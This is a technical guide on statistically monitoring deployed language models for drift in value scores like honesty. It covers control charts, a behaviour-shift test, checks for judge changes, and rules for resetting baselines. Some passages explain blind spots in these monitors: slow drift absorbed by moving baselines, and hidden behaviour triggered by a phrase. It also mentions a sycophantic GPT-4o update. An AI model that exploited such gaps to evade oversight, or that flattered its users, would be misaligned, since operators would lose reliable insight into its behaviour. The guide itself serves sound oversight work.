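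Some measures barely changed during the collapse. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but its coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47 and its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has lost track of the stock can still give the same wrong answer consistently. A value monitor could fail similarly if its judge scored confidence as honesty.

Şenol also ran the dialogues with a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation. This kept accuracy between 0.82 and 0.86 in the easy stationary dialogues after turn 20, so the scheduled changes stood out. But rules developed on GPT-4o-mini failed when Şenol applied them unchanged to the other two models. A CUSUM on average accuracy caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma.

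A simple threshold on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of Llama's 18 drifting dialogues (61%) and 6 of its 12 stationary ones (50%), so an alarm for Llama is almost uninformative. For Gemma, it raised an alarm in 16 of 18 drifting dialogues (89%) and 3 of 12 stationary ones (25%). Those alarms are informative, but the false-alarm rate is five times the target.

Two of the failures had simple causes. In many dialogues, the main monitor was still warming up when the first scheduled change occurred. The ADWIN program lacked one term of its formula and never raised an alarm, although correcting it changed no conclusion. A test run with one large artificial change early in the stream would have exposed both faults.

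A revised CUSUM that used the first 30 turns as its baseline did better. On accuracy, it caught 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 18 drifting dialogues and raised no alarms in the 12 stationary ones. With the same threshold, it caught 14 of Llama's 18 but raised alarms in 3 of the 12 stationary dialogues. Şenol devised this version after seeing the earlier results, so its results need to be confirmed on new data. The main text gives no separate figures for the EWMA, and the study can't show which detector is best.

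### Why one conversation reveals only large drops

Şenol explains part of the failure with a formula for the smallest drop in accuracy that a moving average can reliably reveal. If n is the number of answers in the average, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the change, the drop must be at least:

(1.645σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √n

The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. With an accuracy of 0.8 and 20 answers, the smallest drop detectable in a single check is about 0.24. A monitor that checks every turn from 34 to 100 needs a stricter threshold to keep the same overall false-alarm rate, which raises the smallest detectable drop to 0.38.

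In simulations, the detectors did worse than this bound. With one dialogue, they reached 80% detection only for drops of about 0.5, while the real changes in the study were between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging six dialogues at each turn lowered the detectable drop to 0.2, and averaging 18 lowered it to 0.1.

On the recorded dialogues, a CUSUM on groups of six detected all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two stationary groups, and one of Gemma's raised a false alarm. Even if neither group had raised an alarm, the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Lowering that bound below 5% would require 59 stationary groups with no alarms.

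The study used models that are now old and measured accuracy and reasoning quality on arithmetic tasks, not values. The formula still applies to value scores because it depends only on their noise. If a single honesty score has a standard deviation of 0.25, the smallest fall that an average over 20 turns of one conversation can detect is about 0.14. If batch scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, an average over 20 batches can detect a fall of about 0.011. An operator who worries about drift late in long conversations would therefore do better to score turn 50 in each of 200 conversations than to score 200 turns of one conversation. The failed transfers also suggest setting new limits when switching to a different model.

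### CUSUM on the same scores

The CUSUM chart, the kind that SNAGLINE uses, is the closest rival to an EWMA for small, lasting shifts. To detect a fall, the program keeps a running sum F, which starts at zero:

Fₜ = max(0, Fₜ₋₁ + (m − xₜ)/s − k)

Here m and s are the baseline mean and standard deviation. Each batch adds to a running sum its distance below the mean, in standard deviations, minus an allowance k. The sum never drops below zero, and the program raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. The allowance is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect, so k = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* points out that a CUSUM needs a second sum to detect rises, while a single EWMA covers both directions.

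The ten invented honesty scores that illustrated the EWMA began with 0.79, 0.77 and 0.80. The first is half a standard deviation below the mean of 0.80, and the allowance cancels this shortfall, so F stays at 0. The second is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and raises F to 1. The third equals the mean and lowers F to 0.5. After each of the seven remaining scores, F is 2.0, 2.5, 4.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 5.5. With h = 5, the alarm comes at the tenth batch, the same batch at which the EWMA crossed its limit.

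The averages are also close. This table combines standard CUSUM figures for normal, independent scores with the EWMA figures from Lucas and Saccucci.

| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA with λ = 0.1, L = 2.814 |
|---|---|---|
| None (average run to a false alarm) | 465 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The EWMA detects a shift of half a standard deviation sooner, though a CUSUM with a smaller k would close most of that gap. The CUSUM has less inertia, because a run of high batches can't push F below zero. The delay of 10.4 batches assumes that F starts at zero, so it is the worst average delay for that shift. Mathematicians have proved that no one-sided rule with the same false-alarm run has a shorter worst-case delay than a CUSUM when the scores are independent and the shift is exactly the size the CUSUM was designed for.

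The choice between the two charts matters little in practice. An EWMA is easier to read because its value is an estimate of the current honesty score. An operator who already has an EWMA gains little by replacing it. Correlated batches and baseline errors distort both charts.

### The behaviour-shift test

An operator can compare the full distribution of scores from two versions of a model instead of tracking an average. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does this. Each prompt goes to both the accepted model and the current one, and a scoring function rates both replies from 0 to 1. The test is then an imaginary bet that the two sets of scores differ.

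The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, turns each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5, and learns to give higher numbers to scores typical of the accepted model. If b is the accepted model's score, b′ is the current model's score and φ is the network, each prompt multiplies the wealth by:

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The tolerance ε is the amount of change the operator will ignore. For example, if ε = 0 and the network returns 0.1 for the accepted model's reply and −0.1 for the current model's, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2. Seventeen such prompts in a row would raise it above 20, the threshold for a 5% error rate.

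If the models differ by no more than the tolerance, no bet has a positive expected return, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds however many prompts the operator uses and however often someone checks the result. Ordinary significance tests lack this guarantee because each extra check adds another chance of error.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on toxicity. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a Gemma model to undo their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. With no tolerance, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it took fewer prompts to detect versions that had been altered more. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm in 1 of 24 runs for Llama and none for the other two. A standard test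 repeated after every batch raised false alarms in 2 runs for Llama, none for Mistral and 2 for Gemma. This agrees with the theory, but the two tests' totals differ by only three runs.

Another experiment used five versions of Llama, each fine-tuned on a different group of unrelated tasks. All five became more toxic. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a comparison model trained to refuse less. With a small tolerance, the test flagged all five versions in every run. Random errors in the scoring function slowed detection but left the eventual detection rate about the same.

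At best, the test would be about as fast as an EWMA on the honesty series. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the average falls by 0.02, the best possible bet increases the wealth by about 0.16% per prompt. At that rate, the wealth would take about 1,900 prompts, or nine to ten batches, to reach 20. The network also needs time to learn, and the operator has to pay for replies from the old model too. But the test can detect changes in the shape of the distribution that leave the average unchanged.

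Without a tolerance, the test will eventually report even a trivial difference. But the smallest tolerance in the toxicity experiments, 0.0038, would reduce the bettor's wealth by 0.38% per prompt, more than the 0.16% that the best bet gains from the fall in honesty, so the test would almost never report that fall. Yet the paper defines the distance between two models as the largest average difference that a permitted network can produce between their scores, and in this example that distance is at least about 0.02, five times the tolerance. The paper's proof of eventual detection assumes that the bets grow fast enough, and they can't when the shift is small and the scores are noisy.

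A tolerance also makes the test unsuitable for continuous use, because the wealth keeps shrinking while nothing changes. At 800 prompts a day and a tolerance of 0.0038, it would typically fall below one billionth within a week, and it would have to recover all of that loss before the test could detect a later change. The test is better suited to an audit with a clear start, such as a comparison of the old and new models at each release. The operator should first try the tolerance on a version with a known change.

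Richter and colleagues warn that the test may miss highly isolated changes, such as hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. An EWMA chart has the same weakness. The exact test extends easily to several values, but setting a separate tolerance for each value requires parallel tests with stricter thresholds.

### Adding a few human labels

All of these methods depend on the judge. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many labels from a model with a few from people. The human labels show how far off the model's labels are, and the method corrects the average accordingly.

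Suppose the judge marks 12% of 200 replies as dishonest. On another 20 replies, people mark 15% as dishonest and the judge marks 10%. The judge seems to undercount by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average. The method can give the judge's labels less weight when they have predicted people's labels poorly in recent data.

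The program averages these estimates over all rounds since monitoring began and calculates a lower confidence bound for the average. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the baseline rate plus a tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator chooses, however accurate the judge is. This would be useful in a value monitor, because fresh human labels would also correct for an unannounced update to the judge.

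Combining model labels with human labels sped up detection modestly. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions that became harder from round 200. Each round had one human label and 15 model labels. The true average error passed the permitted level at round 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about round 500, compared with about round 530 for human labels alone. The alarm came sooner with a better judge, at round 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and round 509 with the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The paper's analysis also shows that a weakly informative judge can make the method slower than human labels alone, because the correction widens the range of possible estimates.

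Much of the delay in detecting drift comes from averaging over the whole history, as Welford's running mean does. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library glide, shows the same delay in a simulation. Each week, a judge labeled 100 conversations for invented facts, and people reviewed 20 of them. The alarm threshold was a rate of 30%. When the true rate stayed at 28%, computing a new confidence interval each week gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the library's monitor gave none. In a second stream, the rate began to rise after week 15. The weekly intervals gave their first alarm in week 10, before the rise, and the monitor gave its alarm in week 38, when the true rate had reached almost 55%.

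These are single simulated streams from the software's own developers. The monitor was also set to allow a 30% chance of a false alarm, so with a stricter setting it would have been even slower to detect a change.

### Two kinds of false-alarm guarantee

EWMA and CUSUM charts are set to a chosen average time before a false alarm, so they will eventually raise one. If the average is 500 batches, the chance of at least one within a year is about 95%. The behaviour-shift test and prediction-powered monitoring instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long they run. Şenol limited the chance over a fixed period, aiming for a 5% chance of a false alarm in each 100-turn dialogue. That corresponds to an average of about 1,950 turns before a false alarm. At the 5% rate, an operator who monitored 1,000 stable dialogues of that length separately would get about 50 false alarms.

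An EWMA chart can limit the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period without delaying detection too much. To keep that chance below 5% for one year, the chart needs an average run of about 28,500 batches before a false alarm. If the trend in the run-length table continues, it would then take roughly 19 batches to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with ten when the average run is 500. A permanent limit delays detection more, because the same 5% has to cover every future batch, so a change after years of stability takes longer to detect than one in the first month.

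The average run is the better guarantee when an alarm starts a routine investigation, as it normally does for most value monitors. The operator expects some false alarms, has budgeted staff time for them, and wants the delay to stay the same from year to year.

A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm suits decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as withdrawing or retraining a model. Richter and colleagues give the example of a regulator that certifies a model and later checks through an API whether its behaviour has changed. If the regulator's test had a 95% chance of a false alarm every year, the developer could reasonably dismiss any alarm, but this would be much harder if the chance were limited to 5% over the whole life of the certificate.

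## Responding to an alarm and updating the baseline

When the honesty chart raises an alarm, the investigator should start with the quickest checks, because a fault in the data or the judge would make every later check misleading. A sensible order is missing data, the judge, the prompts, and then the model and its configuration. If the fall in honesty could seriously harm users, the operator should switch to an earlier version before investigating. Xie also lists milder responses, such as sending replies to human reviewers or suspending a single feature.

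### Missing data and a changed judge

Missing scores can lower the average by exactly the amount the chart is designed to detect. If the judge fails on five of 200 replies and the program records zeros, an average of 0.80 drops by 5 × 0.80 / 200 = 0.02. Leaving out the missing replies is safer but can also distort the average. If 20 probes with a usual score of 1 start timing out in every batch, the other 180 average (160 − 20) / 180 = 0.778. The investigator should count the scores in each recent batch, then recalculate the warm-up and recent averages using only the probes scored in both periods.

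To check the judge, the investigator has it rescore stored replies from the warm-up. The replies haven't changed, so any change in their average score comes from the judge. Suppose they averaged 0.80 during the warm-up and average 0.785 now, while the model's new replies average 0.78. The judge accounts for 0.80 − 0.785 = 0.015 of the apparent fall of 0.02. The remaining 0.005 is the difference between old and new replies under the same judge, and since it is only a quarter of a batch's standard deviation, it may well be noise.

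Other results would lead to different conclusions.

| Stored replies, rescored | New replies | Change due to the judge | Change in the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.785 | 0.78 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.77 | 0.78 | −0.03 | +0.01 |

In the last row, the model has become slightly more honest and a harsher judge has hidden the improvement.

This check is fairly precise because it compares two scores for the same reply, so the model's randomness cancels out. If the change in a single reply's score has a standard deviation of 0.10, rescoring 400 replies measures the average change to within about 0.005, and rescoring 1,600 measures it to within about 0.0025. An investigator who rescores only a sample should compare the new average with that sample's original average, which may not be exactly 0.80.

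Real judge changes can shift scores by much more than the drift an operator wants to find. In *Who Drifted*, replacing one Gemini judge with another raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter scoring prompt for the same judge lowered most averages by 0.04 to 0.15 on one dataset and by 0.10 to 0.23 on another.

*Who Drifted* also tests a continuous version of the check, in which the judge keeps rescoring a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. With 200 items and one rescoring for every five positions in the stream, the method detected the new Gemini judge in 60 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. With 50 items and one rescoring for every 20 positions, it did so in 4 of 60 runs on each. When the judge was given a large artificial change, this slower version wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs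 on the first dataset.

An operator could add 20 stored replies to every batch of 200, which would give the judge 10% more replies to score and produce 400 rescored replies every five days. These scores need their own chart, with limits set for a long run between false alarms. A 5% significance test after every rescoring raised a false alarm in 75% of the paper's runs in which nothing changed.

### When subtracting an offset is not enough

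Subtracting 0.015 works only if the new judge scores every kind of reply about 0.015 lower. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by a fairly even margin of about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma model was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral's update was the worst because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

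Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change in the judge. If the judge has only shifted its scale, the operator can correct the scores. If it ranks replies differently, the operator has to rescore the replies, because no correction to the old scores can recover the new order. If it no longer separates good replies from bad ones, the operator shouldn't use it. Their test takes about 200 judge calls, but they formalised its thresholds after seeing some of the data and tested the resulting diagnosis on only two other pairs of judges.

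For honesty, the investigator can compare how much the judge's scores changed on stored replies that originally scored low, middling and high. If the low ones lost 0.05 and the high ones gained 0.02, the average offset would depend on how many of each the sample contained, and it could be wrong for the new replies. A random sample of warm-up replies is therefore better than a set of specially written test cases. Zhang and Yang found a shift of 0.30 standard deviations with Gemma on their selected test set, but only 0.11 on the larger pool. With two versions of GPT-5, the shift was 0.45 on the test set and 0.73 on the pool, so a selected test set can overstate or understate the shift.

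Stored replies also make it much easier to replace a judge on purpose. The operator can rescore every warm-up batch with the new judge and calculate a new mean and standard deviation. This takes hours instead of another four weeks, and the old and new baselines describe the same behaviour.

### Changed prompts, models and configurations

If the judge hasn't changed, the investigator should compare the probes, and any text the program adds around them, with the copies saved at the warm-up. Even a small rewording could explain the fall. For live traffic, the investigator should instead check whether the mix of topics has changed, as it did in the flu-season example.

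The remaining candidates are the model and its configuration. If the logs show several changes in the same week, the investigator can undo them one at a time and rerun the probes after each step. If, for example, restoring the old system prompt brings the honesty score back to 0.80, but restoring everything else leaves it at 0.78, the prompt is the likely cause.

An operator who rents a model from a provider often can't identify what caused an alarm. Chishti and colleagues point out that a change in a hosted model could come from new weights, a new safety policy, a different serving system or ordinary randomness, and that providers rarely disclose enough to tell these apart. They cite Anthropic's report on three bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 without changing its interface, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests.

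A fault like that would affect only some replies. If 16% of replies each scored 0.125 points lower on honesty, the average would fall by 0.02. The investigator should therefore look at individual scores as well as the average. A group of unusually low scores at certain hours, or from one server, suggests a fault in the service, while a small fall across most probes fits a new model or system prompt better.

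### Estimating when the change began

Estimating when the change began narrows the search through the logs. The CUSUM, which adds up shortfalls below the baseline and never drops below zero, gives a simple estimate: the change probably began just after the sum was last at zero. For the ten invented honesty scores, the sum was last at zero after the first batch, so the estimated start is the second batch, one batch after the true start.

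The same calculation shows how uncertain the estimate is. For normal scores and a fall of one standard deviation, each batch adds its shortfall minus 0.5. Without the floor at zero, this number is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the score after the fall divided by its probability before. Adding these numbers from a possible start up to the alarm gives 5.5 for a start at the first or second batch, 5.0 for the fourth and 1.0 for the seventh. A start at the fourth batch is therefore 1.6 times less likely than a start at the first or second (e^0.5), and a start at the seventh is 90 times less likely (e^4.5). The investigator should search the logs for the whole period around the first few batches.

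*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) presents a formal method for estimating when drift began. The method tests every batch up to the alarm as a possible start and keeps the ones it can't reject. These batches form a confidence set that contains the true start with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method works with any detector, including an EWMA chart, as long as the operator can run the detector on simulated scores.

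The 95% holds only for genuine alarms. An EWMA chart will eventually raise a false alarm, and no set of past batches can contain the start of a change that hasn't happened. The paper proves that this restriction is unavoidable for such detectors. An investigator can therefore say that if the model changed, it probably changed between Monday and Wednesday, but those dates are not evidence that it changed.

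The original method needs a description of how scores behaved before the change. Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove this requirement in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*. They assume instead that the order of the scores carries no information within the period before the change or within the period after it. Correlated batches violate this assumption, so the result is only approximate for value scores.

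The newer paper also describes a separate use for each end of the range. Batches before the lower bound probably show the old behaviour, so staff looking for harmful replies can start their review at that bound. Batches after the upper bound probably all show the new behaviour, so an operator who accepts the change can use them to build a new baseline.

### Repeating the measurement

The batches that triggered the alarm tend to exaggerate the fall, because an alarm is more likely when chance has also pushed the scores down. The investigator therefore needs fresh answers to the same probes. The average of eight new batches collected over two days would have a standard error of 0.02 / √8 = 0.0071. If the investigator confirms a fall only when this average is below 0.786, the check would wrongly confirm a fall in a stable model about 2% of the time and miss a real fall of 0.02 about 20% of the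 time.

If the old version is still available, the investigator can run it during the same hours as the current one. The same judge then scores both versions under similar server load, which makes any difference between them easier to interpret. New probes for the same value can show whether the fall in score extends beyond the fixed set of probes.

When the checks and the fresh batches find nothing, the operator should record a probable false alarm and leave the limits unchanged. The smoothed score will return to normal without a reset.

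### Was the change intended?

If the change is real, the staff must decide whether to accept it. Wheeler's *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?* (1996) gives four questions used by Perry Regier of Dow Chemical. Are the data distinctly different from before? Is the reason known? Is the new behaviour desirable? Is it intended, and likely to continue? New limits are appropriate only if every answer is yes. If the reason is unknown, the staff should look for it, and if the behaviour is undesirable, they should remove the cause.

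The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have failed on the third question because the staff didn't want a sycophantic model, even though they knew what had changed. Another operator might edit a medical assistant's system prompt to make the assistant argue harder against dangerous choices. If the assistant's score for respect for autonomy falls from 0.68 to 0.64, and the clinicians who requested the edit have read the new replies and approve of them, the operator can answer yes to all four questions.

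The new baseline then needs enough data. When only the average has moved, Wheeler suggests a shortcut of keeping the old standard deviation and estimating a new mean. He also says that limits begin to settle with 15 to 20 values and that there is little point in revising them after 50. *Number of points required*, a help page for charting software in the programming language R, describes locking the limits after only 12.

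Those numbers suit charts that check each point separately. The mean of 12 honesty batches would typically be off by 0.02 / √12 = 0.0058, which is more than one standard deviation of the EWMA (0.0046). An operator with an EWMA chart should treat such a baseline as provisional and collect about 100 batches, perhaps using a self-starting chart in the meantime. The new period should also cover the usual cycles. The Amazon Web Services guidance *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends including busy and quiet periods and seasonal variation.

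The R help page suggests calculating the new limits from the start of the run of points that raised the alarm. For a value monitor, it seems better to use only batches collected after the alarm, because the batches in that run were selected partly by chance.

### How a moving baseline absorbs slow drift

A baseline that updates automatically avoids these decisions, but it can also accept a harmful change that nobody has reviewed. Suppose an EWMA serves as the baseline and the scores fall by r per batch. Let dₜ be the distance between batch t and the baseline before that batch updates it. The update moves the baseline by λdₜ towards the score, and the next score falls by another r. The next distance is therefore:

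dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − λdₜ + r = (1 − λ)dₜ + r

The distance grows while r is larger than λdₜ and stops growing when the two are equal, at d = r/λ. From then on, the baseline falls at the same rate as the scores.

With r = 0.02 standard deviations per batch and λ = 0.05, the distance settles at 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 standard deviations. For honesty, each batch scores 0.0004 lower than the last, and the baseline stays about 0.008 above the newest score. After 500 batches, or 125 days, honesty has fallen by ten standard deviations, from 0.80 to 0.60, and the distance is still 0.4 standard deviations.

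If scores are normally distributed with a known standard deviation, a test with a threshold of three standard deviations would raise an alarm about once in 180 batches during this decline, compared with once in 330 when nothing is changing. An operator could easily attribute the extra alarms to chance.

A Welford baseline that never freezes fails for a different reason. Its mean lags further and further behind the scores, but the decline also inflates its standard deviation. If there is no noise and the trend starts with the first observation, the first n scores lie r, 2r, 3r, ..., nr below the starting level, and their mean lies r(n + 1)/2 below it. The next score lies r(n + 1) below the starting level, so its distance from the mean is r(n + 1)/2.

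The sample variance of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/12, so the standard deviation of the scores is r√(n(n + 1)/12). Dividing the distance by this standard deviation gives the size of the z-score:

z = [r(n + 1)/2] / [r√(n(n + 1)/12)] = √3 × √((n + 1)/n)

The slope r cancels, so z is the same for a steep decline as for a gentle one. It is largest after two scores, at 2.12, and falls toward √3, or about 1.73, as n grows, so it never reaches 3.

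Noise makes the z-score smaller still, because it adds to the standard deviation without changing the expected distance. If r is in standard deviations of the noise, the expected z-score is approximately:

z ≈ [r(n + 1)/2] / √(1 + r²n(n + 1)/12)

The next table shows the result for r = 0.02. All figures in the last three columns are sizes, in standard deviations.

| Batch | Total fall from the original level | Distance from an EWMA baseline, λ = 0.05 | Expected z-score, Welford baseline never frozen |
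|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 5 | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.40 | 1.71 |

A single noisy batch can still cross three standard deviations in the first few hundred batches. By batch 500, it would have to score more than four standard deviations of the ordinary noise below the trend to do so.

A long stable period before the decline raises the z-score, because the early scores keep the standard deviation small. After 1,000 stable batches, the expected z-score for the same trend would peak at about 2.9. After 100, it would again level off at about 1.7.

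A frozen baseline has neither problem. With λ = 0.1 and L = 3.283, the expected value of the ordinary EWMA chart crosses its lower limit at batch 47, less than 12 days into the decline, when honesty has fallen by about 0.019.

### Fixed and moving limits in a simulation

Frozen limits cause trouble when behaviour ought to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five GPT-4o mini agents that answered 50 questions from memory and learned by questioning one another. Forty questions had permanent answers, while the other ten had answers that changed from time to time, like the answer to a question about the weather. Helm and colleagues reduced the whole group's behaviour at each step to one number and plotted it on a control chart.

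When Helm and colleagues fixed the limits using steps 100 to 300, the series later drifted down and repeatedly crossed the lower limit. These alarms flagged legitimate learning, since agents that could not replace old memories soon answered only about 20% of the changing questions correctly, no better than chance. When the team instead recalculated the limits from the latest 200 steps, the series stayed mostly inside them.

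Limits computed from a moving window of recent scores can detect a lasting shift only until the window fills with new scores. The proof of this assumes independent scores and a shift that moves the average without changing the spread. Suppose honesty falls by one standard deviation and the limits come from the last 200 batches. After 100 batches, half of the window contains scores from the new level, so a new score's expected distance from the window's mean has shrunk to half a standard deviation. After 200 batches, that distance is zero and the alarm rate is the same as before the fall.

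Using a CUSUM or an EWMA with the same moving window doesn't solve the problem. Helm and colleagues explain for the CUSUM that the loss comes from the chart's reference, so a chart that accumulates evidence keeps only the evidence from before the window filled. They also found that a moving baseline can miss a deliberate change if it is slow enough. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this trade-off between tolerating learning and catching slow harm applies to every monitor.

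The study is indirect evidence about value profiles. It compared the two kinds of limits on one simulated series. It calculated each point using later steps as well as earlier ones, which a live monitor couldn't do. It also measured knowledge, which should change when the world does, whereas there is less reason for honesty on a fixed probe set to change.

### Rules for freezing and resetting

The first safeguard for a moving baseline is to freeze it whenever an alarm is open. Suppose scores fall and stay low, and the investigation takes five days, or 20 batches. With λ = 0.05, a baseline that kept updating would move 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of the way to the new level. The new scores might then look nearly normal before anyone had found the cause. The Behavioral AI library already freezes its baseline this way.

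Freezing the baseline at the alarm doesn't remove drift that it absorbed earlier, so the program should save a copy of the baseline every day. After an alarm, the investigator can compare the new scores with the last copy saved before the estimated start of the change.

The operator should also keep the original frozen baseline and report every score's distance from it. If the moving chart raises no alarm but honesty is 0.03 below the original level, something has changed slowly, and someone should read old and new replies side by side. The program only has to store the original mean and standard deviation to make this comparison.

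Capping the baseline's total movement makes that comparison automatic. For honesty, the cap could be 0.02, the smallest fall that matters. In the slow decline described above, the moving baseline would fall to 0.78 after about 69 batches, or 17 days, and the program would stop updating it and raise an alarm. Random noise would rarely move the baseline that far, since its standard deviation is only about 0.003 when the model is stable.

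```
original = frozen baseline mean
moving = original
alarm_open = false
for each batch average x:
    test x against moving
    if the test raises an alarm: alarm_open = true
    if alarm_open is false:
        proposed = moving + 0.05 * (x - moving)
        if proposed is within 0.02 of original:
            moving = proposed
        else:
            alarm_open = true
            report "baseline has reached its cap"
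```

In this program, only a person can close an alarm or reset the baseline. The record of each decision should include the date, the person responsible, the cause, the old and new figures and a sample of the replies they read. Without such a record, a series of small resets can have the same effect as an uncontrolled moving baseline. Four resets of 0.015 each, for example, would lower the honesty baseline by 0.06. The cap should therefore count from the original baseline, so that a reset to 0.785 uses 0.015 of it. Any decision to raise the cap needs its own entry in the record.

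When an update is planned, the operator can make this decision before release. Chishti and colleagues propose gates that compare a new version with written requirements and trigger a review if it fails any of them. An operator could run the probe set on the new version, read the replies behind any large change, and then either reject the update or approve a new baseline. After a reset, the operator should also recalculate everything that depended on the old behaviour, including the correlations between batches and between values. Xie similarly says that uncertainty estimates may need rebuilding after a lasting change.

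A baseline only describes how a model has behaved, so the operator also needs a minimum acceptable score. According to AWS's guidance, normal performance in production may differ from the criteria for release. If the operator decides before launch that the average honesty score must never fall below 0.76, that minimum should stay the same through every baseline reset, unless a change of judge requires converting it to a new scale.
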